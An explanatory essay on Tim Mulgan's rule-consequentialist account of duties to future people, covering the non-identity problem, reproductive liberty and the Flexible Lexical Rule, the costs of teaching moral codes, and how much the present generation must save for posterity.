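# Tim Mulgan's rule consequentialism and obligations to future people

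## The problem of duties to people whose existence depends on us

Tim Mulgan is a moral philosopher at the University of Auckland who also holds a part-time post at the University of St Andrews. According to the University of Auckland's *Life, the universe and everything* (2022), he wrote his doctoral thesis at Oxford on what affluent people owe to distant strangers, and he has since asked much the same question about people distant in time.

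Future people are difficult for moral theory partly because they are distant from us, but also because their existence depends on what people do now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* lists three things that present actions affect: whether future people will exist, how many there will be, and which particular people they will be. Most moral theories take the affected people as given and address how to treat them, but here the agent's choice partly determines who those people are. In *Future People*, his main answer to this problem, Mulgan (2006) tries to build a moral theory that fits our considered judgements and does not make unreasonable demands, even when it covers people who do not exist yet.

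### Three intuitions

Mulgan starts from intuitions, meaning judgements about cases or ideals that we hold before we have a theory. Mulgan (2009), in *Rule Consequentialism and Non-identity*, a chapter that defends the book against its critics, sorts them into two kinds. An intuition is decisive if any acceptable theory must accommodate it. It is merely distinguishing if reasonable theories part ways over it. *Future People* treats three as decisive:

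- The basic wrongness intuition: it is wrong to create, gratuitously, a child whose life contains nothing but suffering.
- The basic collective intuition: it is wrong for the present generation to make later generations suffer gratuitously.
- The basic liberty intuition: there is no general duty to have children, and no general duty not to have them.

These intuitions are deliberately modest. Hardly anyone would deny the first two, and the word "gratuitously" excludes the difficult cases where the suffering achieves something. Mulgan wants tests that look impossible to fail because he thinks two familiar moral principles fail them. He admits that no intuition is beyond dispute, since "there is always a niche in the philosophical marketplace" for the first person to reject it.

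### Mary's choice

The problem comes from a puzzle Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit distinguished choices that affect what happens to a fixed set of future people (same people choices) from choices that also affect who those people will be (different people choices). Mulgan and Elizabeth Ashford retell one of Parfit's examples in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractualism.

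Mary is deciding when to have a child. Because of a rare medical condition, a child born in winter will have serious ailments, though its life will still be worth living. If she waits until summer, she will have a healthy child, but it will be a different child, from a different egg and sperm. Waiting is mildly inconvenient, since she would rather not be heavily pregnant in hot weather, so she has the winter child.

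Most people think Mary acts wrongly, but it is hard to say whom she has wronged. The winter child has a life worth living and would never have existed if she had waited, so it can hardly complain that she didn't. The summer child does not exist, so it has no complaints. This is the non-identity problem. Many choices change who will exist, so the people who later live with the results cannot say that the choice made them worse off.

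The problem extends well beyond family planning. Rivka Weinberg explains in a 2006 review of *Future People* that a policy takes up or frees people's time, which changes who meets whom and when, and so which sperm fertilises which egg. After a century or two, a large policy will probably have led to an entirely different population of people. Mulgan accordingly uses "non-identity problem" for something broader than Mary's case. Different people choices are common, we often cannot tell whether we face one, and philosophers designed most moral theories for choices that do not affect who exists. Melinda Roberts (2024), in *The Nonidentity Problem*, still ranks the problem among the most challenging in population ethics.

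What Mulgan calls the simple person-affecting principle holds that an act can be wrong only if some particular person is worse off than that same person would have been had the agent done something else. If a couple knowingly creates a child whose life will be unbroken agony, and nobody already alive suffers as a result, the only possible victim is the child. But if the couple had refrained, there would have been no child, and so no level of well-being to compare with the child's actual one. If we cannot compare existence with non-existence, the child is not worse off, and the principle implies that the couple has done nothing wrong. This result holds however horrific the child's life is, so the principle violates the wrongness intuition.

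Much of the argument depends on that "if". Many defenders of person-affecting views reply that a life not worth living is worse, for the person living it, than never existing. If they are right, the child in agony does have a complaint. But the reply cannot help with Mary, whose winter child has a life worth living, or with a generation that squanders resources and leaves behind people who are poor but still glad to be alive. Mulgan aims his argument at the most shocking case, but it seems to me stronger in the milder ones.

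### The trouble with always doing the most good

Simple consequentialism, also called act consequentialism, easily explains why Mary's choice was wrong. It holds that the right act is always the one that produces the most valuable outcome, no matter which child's life contains the value. The value of a healthy summer child outweighs a mild inconvenience, so Mary should have waited. Creating a life of pure suffering for no reason is wrong on the same grounds.

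The liberty intuition rules out both a duty to have a child and a duty not to have one. Suppose an affluent person is deciding whether to have a child, and what Mulgan calls the total view is correct, so that the value of an outcome is the total well-being in it. Having the child adds a whole happy life to the world, while not having one frees up a great deal of money and time for other uses. Mary Warnock, in *Horizons of moral duties* (2006), a review of the book for *Times Higher Education*, gives the examples of donating to Oxfam, or training as a doctor and spending one's life treating AIDS patients in Africa. The person must choose whichever option produces the higher total, and has a choice only if the totals are exactly equal. Mulgan thinks the calculation usually comes out against having children in rich countries, because the parents could always do more good by giving the money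 away, but the objection holds whichever way it comes out, since either result imposes a duty.

Mulgan argues that replacing the total view with a better theory of value, as many consequentialists try to do, leaves half the problem unsolved. Simple consequentialism also asks too much when nobody's existence is at stake, for instance when it requires people to give to famine relief until giving more would do no further good. The rival theories of value all agree in such cases, so switching between them doesn't make simple consequentialism any less demanding.

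That complaint is called the demandingness objection, which holds that a moral theory is implausible if it requires more sacrifice than morality can reasonably require. In *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*, Sauchelli (2025) distinguishes two ways in which consequentialism can be too demanding, both of which apply to simple consequentialism. It can require people to be impartial, so that a parent may not favour their own child over a stranger, and it can require them to do as much good as possible every time they act.

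In *Future People*, Mulgan treated the loss of reproductive freedom as another instance of excessive demands. Roberts objected in a review of the book that the problem actually came from adding up well-being across people. By 2009 Mulgan had conceded that his emphasis on demandingness was "at best, misleading", and he used two cases to show why. Two affluent people each spend their money on themselves. One could have given it to a charity for people who are already alive and badly off, and the other could have used it to create a new happy person. Both alternatives would have produced the same total value, so simple consequentialism implies that the two people acted equally wrongly. Yet the first seems open to criticism in a way that the second does not, and the size of the sacrifice cannot explain the difference.

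In his revised diagnosis, Mulgan blames what he calls impersonalism, the idea that right and wrong depend only on how much value an act produces and never on how that value is spread across particular lives. Impersonalism makes the theory demanding and commits it to Parfit's "no difference view", on which it makes no moral difference whether a choice affects the same people or different ones. This seems a better diagnosis than the one in the book, but it also means that a replacement theory must do more than reduce the demands on people.

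### Contracts with people who cannot bargain

In the social contract tradition, justice consists of the terms that rational, self-interested people would agree to under fair conditions. Mulgan thinks this tradition is poorly suited to explaining our obligations to future people. Such agreements rest on reciprocity, and he argues in *Rawls and the future* (2011), a chapter of his later book *Ethics for a Broken World*, that the people of the far future "can offer us nothing in return" for our restraint. In his "time bomb" example, we build the cheaper of two power plants, which benefits us and is harmless for several centuries but then leaks radiation over whoever is living nearby. Nobody who could be a party to our agreement has any reason to object. Some contract theorists accept this consequence and say that we owe such people nothing as a matter of justice, though we may happen to care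 about them.

John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) revived the social contract tradition, tried to account for duties to future people by assuming that the parties to the contract care about their descendants. Mulgan objects that this assumption is ad hoc and its results unpredictable, and Weinberg finds the objection persuasive. In *A Contract on Future Generations?*, Stephen Gardiner reaches a similar view of contract theories in general, and adds that relations between generations create a worse collective action problem than the usual prisoner's dilemma.

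Fausto Corvino disputes that reciprocity is missing. In *Why we need future generations* (2022), he argues that future generations benefit people living now by allowing us to keep a forward-looking economy that preserves its capital. That may well be a reason to want successors. It is less clear that it is a reason not to plant a time bomb set to go off in five hundred years, since the bomb need not disturb the economy in the meantime.

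T. M. Scanlon's contractualism does without bargaining. It holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. This requires only someone to whom we could justify ourselves, and as Ashford and Mulgan say in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the victims of a radiation leak fit that description. But Mary's case is again a problem, because it is unclear who could reject a principle that lets her have the winter child. Ashford and Mulgan suggest that she fails to respect her future child, whoever that turns out to be, but they leave it as a challenge to turn this into a complaint that the winter child could make. Finneron-Burns (2016), in *Contractualism and the Non-Identity Problem*, argues that Scanlon's theory can solve the problem.

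Weinberg makes the more general objection that Mulgan conflates two kinds of person-affecting theory. On a narrow theory, a wrong must have an identified victim, so non-identity is a real threat. A wide theory is concerned with how an act or policy affects people in general, whoever they are. Weinberg argues that Rawls's theory is wide, because it compares how people fare under different rules without requiring them to be the same individuals. A Rawlsian can therefore say that parents wrong their child when they break just rules about having children, without claiming that the child would have been better off otherwise. Weinberg also doubts that Mulgan should give the non-identity problem so much weight in a book where he is otherwise suspicious of counter-intuitive conclusions.

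The distinction between wide and narrow theories seems right, and it refutes the claim that contract theories as a class cannot condemn gratuitous harm to future people. It does not solve the reciprocity problem, as Weinberg accepts. Adopting a wide theory may also have a drawback. Parfit proposed that contractualists should count impartial reasons, which do not depend on who in particular benefits, and Ashford and Mulgan warn that this revision may make contractualism converge with rule consequentialism, Mulgan's own view.

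In the 2009 chapter, Mulgan concedes more than before, assuming that some existing person-affecting theories satisfy both the wrongness intuition and the liberty intuition. In one of the better arguments for these theories, an airline turns a passenger away because of his race, and the plane then crashes. The airline wronged him, even though he would have died if it had let him board. So it is possible to wrong people without making them worse off, and perhaps parents can wrong a child by creating it even when its life is worth living.

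After this concession Mulgan can no longer argue by elimination. He says consequentialists are now "on the back foot" because they have to show that their theory can meet the basic intuitions and that it offers something its rivals lack. For the second task, he proposes a variation on Mary's case. Betty has her child in winter on a whim, when a summer child would have had a better life and Betty would have been no worse off. The winter child has no serious ailments and a very worthwhile life, so it is hard to see how a person-affecting theorist could fault Betty. A consequentialist can at least object that she could have had a child with a better life. Mulgan does not claim that the intuition that Betty acted wrongly is decisive, and many philosophers would reject it.

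### Judging codes instead of acts

Mulgan's own theory is a form of rule consequentialism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) defines as the view that rules should be selected solely by how good their consequences are, and that those rules determine which acts are wrong. The idea goes back at least to George Berkeley in 1712. Mulgan adapts Brad Hooker's recent version. An act is wrong if and only if it is forbidden by the ideal code, which is the set of rules that would produce the most expected well-being if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation internalized it.

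A simple consequentialist deciding whether to have a child compares the good it would do with the good of, for example, making a donation instead. A rule consequentialist asks which code would be best for everyone to grow up with, and then checks whether that code permits having the child. The code can permit an act even when another act would have done more good, so there is room for freedom. The wrongness intuition is easy to satisfy, since a code that let people create miserable lives for no reason would plainly do worse than one that did not. The liberty intuition is harder to satisfy, because Mulgan has to show that the best code would leave people free to decide about children.

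In an earlier paper, *One False Virtue of Rule Consequentialism, and One New Vice*, Mulgan argued that rule consequentialism would be no less demanding in practice than simple consequentialism. By the time of *The Demands of Consequentialism* (2001), he had come to think that rule consequentialism was the best answer to the demandingness objection in most same people choices. *Future People* extends that answer to choices about who will exist.

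## How the best moral code is chosen, and what it says about having children

How we pick the ideal code determines whether it leaves people free to have children or not. We estimate how much well-being would follow if a new generation grew up with each candidate code, then subtract the effort and lost well-being involved in getting people to internalise it. The ideal code is the one with the highest remainder. To judge an act, we ask what someone who had internalised that code would do.

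Suppose, using invented figures, that a code of complete impartiality would produce 100 units of well-being in a generation that had absorbed it, but getting children to absorb it would use up 50. A milder code would produce only 80 units, but teaching it would use up only 10. The milder code is better, by 70 units to 50, so an act that it permits isn't wrong, even if the stricter code forbids it.

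Which code is best depends heavily on what counts as teaching it. Mulgan assumes that children learn the code in the normal way, from family, teachers and the wider culture, without central indoctrination. He also assumes that the learners are a new generation, so the difficulty of getting adults to give up their existing beliefs doesn't count against a code. A code that most adults today would find alien could therefore still be the best one.

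Nobody could carry out this calculation for whole codes, and Mulgan doesn't expect to. He thinks we can establish that the ideal code contains certain general types of rule, including permission to favour one's family, a ban on murder and a requirement to keep promises. We then hold those rules fixed and ask how someone disposed to follow them would most naturally respond to a disputed case. If some society has successfully taught a rule, we at least know that humans can learn it. Mulgan even treats a coherent and appealing moral theory as evidence of this kind, since it suggests that people could see the world that way.

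*Future People* also acknowledges that this way of choosing a code may be circular. To compare codes we must know which human projects are valuable, but if only permissible projects are valuable, we must already have chosen a code to know which those are. An account of valuable ends that doesn't presuppose a theory of right action would avoid the circularity, but the book only sketches a theory of value.

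### Hooker's version and Mulgan's

As Sauchelli explains, Hooker's ideal code is the one that would produce the most well-being if about 90% of a population of people with ordinary self-interest and attachments accepted it. Accepting a rule involves more than obeying it, including feeling guilty when you break it, resenting others who break it, and encouraging people to follow it. Many people accept a principle about giving to charity but fail to live up to it, and many obey laws they don't believe in.

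This distinction is Hooker's answer to an old objection, which Mulgan traces to David Lyons. The objection is that the best possible rule is "always do whatever produces the best consequences", so rule consequentialism collapses into simple consequentialism. That might be true if we only had to imagine everyone obeying the rule perfectly, but a population that merely accepted it would do much worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons: people often lack the information to work out what is best, finding it out can take more time or effort than the decision is worth, and they make mistakes, especially when biased or in a hurry. They may also stop trusting one another, because anyone might break a promise after deciding that it would do more good, though philosophers disagree about whether trust would break down.

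In 2006 and 2009 Mulgan kept close to Hooker's formula. In *How should utilitarians think about the future?* (2017), his central question is slightly different: what moral code should we teach the next generation? He calls the best one the "ideal moral outlook", a broader term than "code" because an outlook can include virtues as well as rules. Sauchelli describes the procedure as ranking outlooks by the expected consequences of trying to teach them, across a range of possible futures, and choosing the one with the highest expected well-being after subtracting any well-being lost in teaching it.

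Hooker fixes how many people accept the code and asks what follows. Mulgan's later version fixes only what we try to teach, and people then respond as they actually would. If a third of them would ignore some exacting rule, the results of teaching it already reflect that. In Hooker's version, the same resistance matters only because it makes 90% acceptance harder to reach. *From Compliance, to Acceptance, to Teaching* (2020) defends the move to teaching. It argues that the standard case for acceptance wrongly assumes compliance is the only alternative, and that the supposed advantages of acceptance in fact favour teaching.

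### Departures from an ideal

In 2009 Mulgan tried to give a better rationale for counting the burden of teaching a moral code, which may otherwise look like a device for getting comfortable answers. He presented the features of rule consequentialism as a series of departures from an act-consequentialist ideal, each made because humans are finite and fallible.

The ideal code for "perfect utilitarian calculating machines", which never make mistakes and have no favourites, would be simple consequentialism. The ideal code for humans differs because of several human characteristics. Humans miscalculate, so they need definite rules about promises, theft and killing. They love particular people and can't be trained out of it, so the code lets them be partial. They first learn morality in a small circle of relationships, so the code includes obligations to particular people. They do better when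 they run their own lives, so the code leaves them some freedom. Nobody can foresee the dilemmas the next generation will face, so it's better to teach flexible general rules than a detailed code for the problems we expect.

On this account, the content of morality depends on contingent facts, and Mulgan accepts some odd consequences. If coercion worked better than choice for some creatures, and rule consequentialism applied to them at all, their ideal code would permit widespread coercion. Other creatures might care so little about future people that any attempt to teach them concern would backfire. For them, the theory would not support even the intuition that it is wrong to create a child who only suffers. Several reviewers of *Future People* objected to how much the book relies on empirical claims. Mulgan replies that these are deep facts about human nature, and asks what else an ethic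 for humans could depend on.

That seems a fair answer to the worry about contingency, but a harder objection remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most act consequentialists already want people to decide by following rules, for these same reasons. They still think an act is wrong if some alternative would have done more good. They could accept everything in the last two paragraphs about human weakness and conclude only that we need good rules of thumb.

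Mulgan's response depends on his view that morality is a code that enables a community of humans to live together in a way that promotes their well-being. He offers this as a normative proposal about why morality matters to us, and says explicitly that he isn't describing how it evolved or what the word means. If morality is such a shared code, there is little point in asking how well a code would work if people acquired it "as if by magic". But Mulgan has no argument that would force a simple consequentialist to accept the proposal.

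### Why the code leaves people free

Hooker applied the theory to reproduction only briefly, with the example of a nephew who refuses to have children. Hooker thinks the right test is what would happen if everyone *felt free* to refuse. Plenty of people would still have children because they want to, so there is no need to teach a duty to reproduce. If the test were what would happen if everyone actually refused, there would seem to be a reason to condemn the nephew, since humanity would die out.

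Mulgan argues that a code forbidding everyone to have children would end humanity within a lifetime. A more selective ban, say on affluent people whose money could do more good elsewhere, would avoid extinction, but millions of people would have to suppress a strong and ordinary desire and feel guilty if they failed. Compulsory reproduction would push people into parenthood against their own judgement of their circumstances, and those who remained childless would have to see themselves, and be seen by others, as wrongdoers. Since internalising a rule includes learning guilt and resentment, we have to count these effects among each code's consequences even if no law enforces the rule.

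The positive case comes from John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian who defended individual liberty because of its good effects. Mulgan claims that, given what humans are like, things go better overall when people make the major decisions about their own lives. Some will choose badly, which makes things worse from an impersonal point of view. Freedom may compensate for this partly because people choose better for themselves than others would choose for them. But Mulgan also suggests that freedom may itself be part of human well-being. In that case, a person who would have had two children anyway still loses something if they are morally required to have two.

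Mulgan admits that his case for a liberal code works only if we can be reasonably confident that free people will have neither far too few children nor far too many. *Future People* drew on studies that the economist Amartya Sen had made prominent to argue that reproductive freedom doesn't threaten human survival. Mosquera (2022), in *Rule-consequentialism, procreative freedom, and future generations*, challenges the argument by pointing to both risks. Very low fertility can't sustain a population and could eventually lead to extinction, while excessive procreation would also keep a liberal code from having the best consequences. A rule consequentialist would have to rule out both outcomes without giving up the liberal approach that made the theory attractive.

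The challenge is serious because Hooker's remark about the nephew is an empirical prediction, and even if "plenty of people" will want children, there may not be enough of them in every generation. A rule consequentialist could respond that a code can encourage parenthood, or make it easier, without creating a duty. If that failed, the theory would imply that people should not be free to choose whether to have children, contrary to the liberty intuition. Mulgan takes up an extreme version of the difficulty, in which extinction is already near, in *From Brad to worse* (2022).

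### The Flexible Lexical Rule

The freedom is not unlimited. *Future People* sets out its limits in what Mulgan calls the Flexible Lexical Rule, which tells people to "reproduce if and only if you want to", so long as they meet two conditions:

- They are reasonably sure that the child will enjoy a life above the lexical level.
- They are very sure that the risk of the child's life falling below the zero level is very small.

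The zero level is the point below which a life is not worth living. The lexical level is much higher, and Weinberg describes it as a reasonably successful autonomous life, relative to one's culture. If one good is lexically more valuable than another, then once we have enough of it, no amount of the lesser good can make up for losing a significant part of it. Mulgan thinks that lives in which people successfully pursue valuable goals differ in kind from lives in which they can't, so we can't simply trade one kind against the other.

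The two conditions require different degrees of confidence because the failures are not equally bad. A child who falls somewhat short of an autonomous life may still be glad to be alive, and a code that required certainty of autonomy would prohibit nearly everyone from having children. A life below zero is bad for the person who lives it, so prospective parents need to be much surer of avoiding that. For example, a couple might expect their child to have a decent education and a choice of work, but live in a region where the economy might collapse. They may go ahead if a collapse is unlikely and if, even in a collapse, the child would face hardly any risk of a life of unrelieved misery.

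The rule also matches the common-sense view that we have no duty to create happy people but do have a duty not to create miserable ones. Mulgan derives this asymmetry from considering what to teach people, rather than from his theory of value. On the total view, which he treats as compatible with his theory, a happy life adds value just as a miserable one subtracts it.

### Testing the theory on three cases

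Mulgan's 2009 cases show how far the theory departs from simple consequentialism. The least settled case is that of Betty, who has her child in winter on a whim. Simple consequentialism implies that her choice is wrong, and Mulgan classifies it as blatant satisficing, meaning that she deliberately settles for a good enough result when she could achieve a better one without sacrifice. He has argued elsewhere that such satisficing is unjustified when the same people exist either way, and he asks why it should be any more justified when different people would exist.

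On its own, the Flexible Lexical Rule seems to permit Betty to have her child in winter on a whim, because she wants a child and the child will have a very worthwhile life. A rule telling people to create the happier of two possible children would presumably produce more well-being, if people would follow it, so Mulgan first suggests that the ideal code might condemn her. But the code also includes dispositions that focus on how particular people fare, and no particular person is worse off because of Betty's choice. Mulgan says he is unsure which disposition would govern the case for someone who had internalised the whole code. The usual argument for freedom is weak here, because Betty gains nothing from having her child in winter. The remaining drawback of condemning her is that people would be taught that they need a justification for when they conceive.

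Debbie and Sally both choose on a whim to give birth in winter, and each has a child with a lower quality of life than a child born in summer would have had. Because their medical conditions differ, Debbie's choice determines which child exists, while Sally would have had the same child in either season. Simple consequentialism implies that their choices are equally wrong. Some person-affecting theorists hold that Sally may have done something wrong but Debbie can't have. Mulgan wants a middle position, on which Debbie has good reasons to wait for summer and Sally perhaps has additional ones.

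His theory supports this because of how people learn morality. Children start with rules about particular people, such as not hitting your brother or keeping a promise to your friend. They naturally carry those attitudes into later life, where the attitudes give Sally a reason to wait that Debbie lacks, because Sally's own child will be worse off if she doesn't. The code also includes general benevolence, which applies to both women. The ideal code couldn't say that only harm to particular people matters. Someone who had internalised the ideal code wouldn't leave a bomb in a forest to explode in two centuries, even on learning that planting it would change who was alive by then. Humans can learn a code that condemns the bomber, since we have done so, and that code works better than one that doesn't condemn him. The best code humans could learn must therefore condemn him too.

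Mulgan goes further and argues that humans could not internalise the no difference view at all, because it requires complete impartiality, while any partiality depends on caring about who in particular someone is. This is less convincing, because Debbie could care far more about her own child than about other people's and still think she has just as much reason as Sally to wait, since the child will be hers whether or not she waits. Parents' partiality towards their children doesn't by itself settle whether it matters that the choice changes which child they have.

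The theory is most helpful with the two affluent people who spend their money on themselves, whom Mulgan calls Mary and Martha (this Mary is not the one in Parfit's example). Mary could have helped people already alive, and Martha could have created a happy person. According to simple consequentialism, they act equally wrongly. Under the ideal code, Martha has no duty to create a happy person if she doesn't want a child, whereas Mary is subject to a requirement of benevolence, though how much it requires of her is a separate question.

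Hooker's test explains the difference well. If everyone felt free not to have children, there would still be many children, but if everyone felt free to ignore people in need, many of those people would get no help. So there is a strong case for teaching a duty to help existing people and a much weaker one for a duty to create happy people, even when a single act of either kind would do the same amount of good. Simple consequentialism evaluates each act on its own, so it can't distinguish the two women.

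### A threshold that varies, and a more direct route

Because the lexical level is relative to culture, having a child with the same prospects might be permissible in one society and impermissible in another. This can seem unfair. A poor society might set the level so low that the rule protects children from very little, while a rich one might set it so high that its poorer members, or parents who expect a child with a disability, appear to do wrong by having children.

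Mulgan thinks some variation is unavoidable, because people form their goals within a community and nobody can lead a successful autonomous life in isolation. An education that prepares someone for most careers in a farming village may prepare them for very few in a modern city. But he denies that this makes him a relativist, since only a few interpretations of the level are reasonable within any society. The requirement to avoid a life below zero also makes no reference to local standards of success. This deals with the poor society better than the rich one, where expectations may keep rising even though children's lives are getting no worse. The answer in the rich society depends on whether the higher threshold is a reasonable interpretation of a successful life, and the rule leaves that to judgement.

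Weinberg finds the rule itself reasonable but suggests that it might be more persuasive to argue for it directly, without rule consequentialism. The rule consequentialist argument requires many claims about teaching and human nature, and she is suspicious of how often Mulgan dismisses counter-intuitive rules as too hard to teach. She says it is no great surprise if a theory that works this way agrees with most of our intuitions. Without relying on predictions about birth rates, one could argue that parents owe their children a good chance of an autonomous life, and that people should otherwise be free to decide for themselves.

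Mulgan's best reply concerns cases where intuitions conflict. A direct argument does little to help two people who disagree about Betty, whereas a rule consequentialist can at least say what would settle the matter. If we found a community with a different moral code that was clearly flourishing better than ours, Mulgan thinks we should conclude that its code was superior and try to move our views on disputed cases towards it. The theory could therefore in principle overturn an intuition, which partly answers Weinberg's suspicion. But nobody has found such a community, and the method has so far produced no verdict on Betty.

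Weinberg also proposes a rival method, a social contract in which each person chooses the rules under which they will both be born and have children. Someone choosing only as a future child might favour very strict rules, which would guarantee a good life to the few who were born. But the same rules will later limit their freedom to become a parent, so they have a reason not to make them too strict. This method thus balances the interests of parents and children without any estimate of the burden of teaching the rules to a generation. Mulgan later devoted a chapter of *Philosophy for an Ending World* to Weinberg's contractualist ethic of procreation, followed by one on the collective consequentialist alternative.

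## How much the present generation must give up

Being free to choose whether to have children does not settle what else people owe later generations. Each generation also decides how much to consume, how much to invest and which resources to use up. If everyone's well-being counts equally, whenever they live, the present generation may have to make enormous sacrifices in these decisions.

In his talk *What does the future ask of us?* at the Global Priorities Institute, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2019) sets out the problem using a model from the economist Partha Dasgupta. The model assumes an endless line of generations, all the same size, with equal wealth within each. Every generation inherits some capital, consumes part of it and leaves the rest to earn a return, r, for its successors. Each period carries a small constant chance of extinction, δ. A third parameter, η, measures how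 fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, a 10% rise in consumption is worth the same to a rich generation as to a poor one.

To maximise expected well-being across all generations, each generation should save roughly (r − δ) ÷ (η × r) of its output. With a return (r) of 4%, an extinction risk (δ) of 0.1% and η at 1, this comes to 97.5%. The figure is so high because each generation can reinvest what the last one saved, so the benefits continue for as long as humanity does. With η at 2, the figure is about 49%. *Summary: Moral demands and the far future*, Southan's digest of Mogensen's paper, gives a range of 50% to 97.5% of net income for models that don't discount the future.

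Elizabeth Ashford has defended utilitarianism by arguing that its demands are heavy because the world is in a constant emergency, with so many people's vital interests under threat. But in this model nobody is poorer than their contemporaries and the economy is growing, so an emergency can't explain the heavy demands.

The obvious ways of lowering the figure don't work well. Many economists discount well-being simply because it comes later, but it is hard to see why someone's date of birth should matter, and according to Southan the discount would have to be implausibly steep. Dasgupta suggests a higher η, between 2 and 4, so that extra consumption for richer descendants counts for less. But a higher η also makes the demand to give to the poor today even more extreme. If you are ten times richer than someone, a pound is worth 10 times as much to them as to you when η is 1, 100 times when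 η is 2, and 10,000 times when η is 4.

A personal prerogative, which permits people to give their own lives more weight than other people's, has a similar problem. If 10^16 people could live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives in expectation. Mogensen points out that a prerogative would excuse you from dying to achieve this only if it let you value your own life at more than 100 million times a stranger's.

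### The code between generations

The ideal code in *Future People* requires much less. In Weinberg's account, each generation must consider the interests of later ones, leave them at least as well off as itself and better off if possible, and not deplete resources they will need. People may pursue their own projects and those of their group, provided this doesn't burden later generations too heavily. They may also put their own group first to some extent, though other people's needs and the group's past wrongs limit this. Nobody has to maximise the number or the happiness of future people.

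In Mogensen's model, a generation that consumed the whole return on its capital would still pass on as much as it had inherited. Its successors would be no worse off, so it would meet the code's minimum requirement with a savings rate of zero. The words "if possible better off" imply that it should save more, but they don't determine what rate between zero and 97% it should choose.

Mulgan's theory ranks codes by how much well-being they would produce, so he can't settle on a low figure merely because it seems reasonable. He has to explain why a code that did more for the future wouldn't be better, and his explanation is that it would be harder to teach.

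Another invented example shows how easily this limit could fail. A moderate code would produce 100 units of well-being, but teaching it would use up 10, leaving 90. A demanding code, which required people to save much of their income for later generations, would produce 130, but teaching it would use up 60, leaving 70, so the moderate code is better. The demanding code would be better if teaching it used up less than 40, or if teaching it still used up 60 but it produced more than 150. Mulgan's moderate conclusion therefore depends on two quantities that nobody has measured, and critics have questioned both.

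### Could people learn a more demanding code?

In his 2009 chapter, Mulgan considers a rule requiring people to sacrifice all their own interests for those of future people. He claims that any human population would regard the rule as unreasonably demanding, so nobody could successfully teach it. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that people couldn't learn one of the many possible codes between this one and the moderate one, such as a code requiring them to save 30% of their income for posterity.

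Weinberg thinks Mulgan should demonstrate the teaching costs and weigh them against the possible gains. Children raised on a demanding form of consequentialism, in a society where most people had been too, might not find it especially hard to accept. They might even find it deeply intuitive, as Mill seems to have expected. Even if the teaching costs were high, the gains could justify them. The objection applies especially to Mulgan because he asks what a new generation could learn, and our own aversion to a rule is weak evidence that they would share it.

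Sauchelli gives the example of Buddhist novices, who learn an impersonal ethics based on the belief that there is no enduring self. He adds that people have also learned to accept human sacrifice, witch hunts and suicide attacks, and he doubts that teaching people to accept these practices took much effort beyond starting early.

The atrocities are weaker evidence than they look. Mulgan denies that simple consequentialism could be part of a code that maximised human well-being over the long term, but he doesn't deny that a community could train itself to believe in it, so the history of witch hunting doesn't count against his claim. The Buddhist example is better, although novices are a small part of any population and the ideal code has to suit the overwhelming majority. But if people can easily learn a demanding code, Mulgan's answer requires him to show that they would live badly under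 it, and people can save 30% for their great-grandchildren and still have a pretty good life.

How hard it is to teach a moral code may also vary from one society to another. In *Philosophy for an Ending World* (2025), Mulgan argues that deep moral change requires people who can invent new ethical possibilities and people who can put them into practice, and that both depend on inherited concepts, public debate and supportive institutions. Sauchelli accepts that change will be difficult where these are missing, but he thinks most liberal societies already have the kind of education that could make people less partial towards their own generation. He doesn't estimate how difficult the change would be either, so his argument gives reason to doubt Mulgan's moderate code but doesn't establish a more demanding one.

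### Whether difficulty of teaching is the right kind of reason

Sauchelli has another objection, which better estimates wouldn't answer. Suppose Mulgan's theory permits you to spend fifteen minutes counting the blades of grass on your lawn when you could have been helping your local community. The theory would permit this because teaching people not to do such things is too burdensome overall. That seems an odd reason for the act to be permissible, since a rule can be hard to learn for accidental reasons unrelated to what morality may reasonably require.

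Mulgan's defence of a contingent morality is partly an answer to this kind of worry. He argues that how hard a code is to teach reflects how well it fits human beings and their situation, so on this view the difficulty matters as a sign of poor fit. Mulgan accepts that this makes the intuitive appeal of rule consequentialism "entirely contingent", whereas a libertarian theory, on which people have only the obligations they voluntarily take on, would not depend on facts about human beings and their situation. He adds that if new evidence overturned our view of human nature, we should change our moral views too.

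This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't guarantee that the code will stay moderate. If psychologists found that children could learn to care about distant generations with little difficulty, Mulgan would have to accept the heavier demands that followed.

Sauchelli tries to specify which difficulties in teaching a rule count against it. He uses the philosopher Edouard Machery's definition of human nature as the traits humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. These probably include some partiality and an instinct for self-preservation. A rule that required parents to neglect their children would conflict with such traits, and the difficulty of teaching it would be a good reason to reject it, but unfamiliarity alone would not be.

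But the repair is incomplete, as Sauchelli acknowledges. Some people are naturally aggressive, and teaching them restraint can be hard, yet that is no reason to prefer a code more lenient towards violence. We need a further standard for which natural traits should limit morality's demands. That standard then seems to explain most of the limits that Mulgan attributed to the difficulty of teaching a demanding code.

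### When survival is at stake

The other quantity in the toy calculation is how much good a demanding code would do. Hooker's ideal code requires people to prevent disasters, even if this means breaking its other rules. He limits this requirement because an unlimited one would take too much effort to teach. As Sauchelli explains, Hooker's limit lets people count what they have already given over their lives instead of treating each new appeal in isolation. Most affluent people can donate £20 once with little sacrifice, but not a thousand times.

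Patrick Kaczmarek argues in *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* (2016) that the cost of teaching a rule can't limit how much it demands when the disaster is human extinction. His example again assumes 10^16 potential future lives. Reducing the probability of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point then adds 100 billion expected lives. Next to gains that large, even a very high cost to the generation that has to learn the rule looks small. The argument assumes that creating additional happy lives has value. For readers who reject this, Kaczmarek suggests replacing extinction with Mulgan's broken world, where resources can't meet everyone's basic needs.

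If every later generation must also learn the rule, the burden falls on all 10^16 people, and the size of the future cancels out of the calculation. The rule is then worth teaching only if each person gives up less than one hundred-thousandth of a life's well-being for it. This test is much harder to pass, though a rule that nearly everyone accepted would presumably reduce the risk by far more than 0.00001. Kaczmarek's conclusion is most secure for dangers that a single generation can remove for good.

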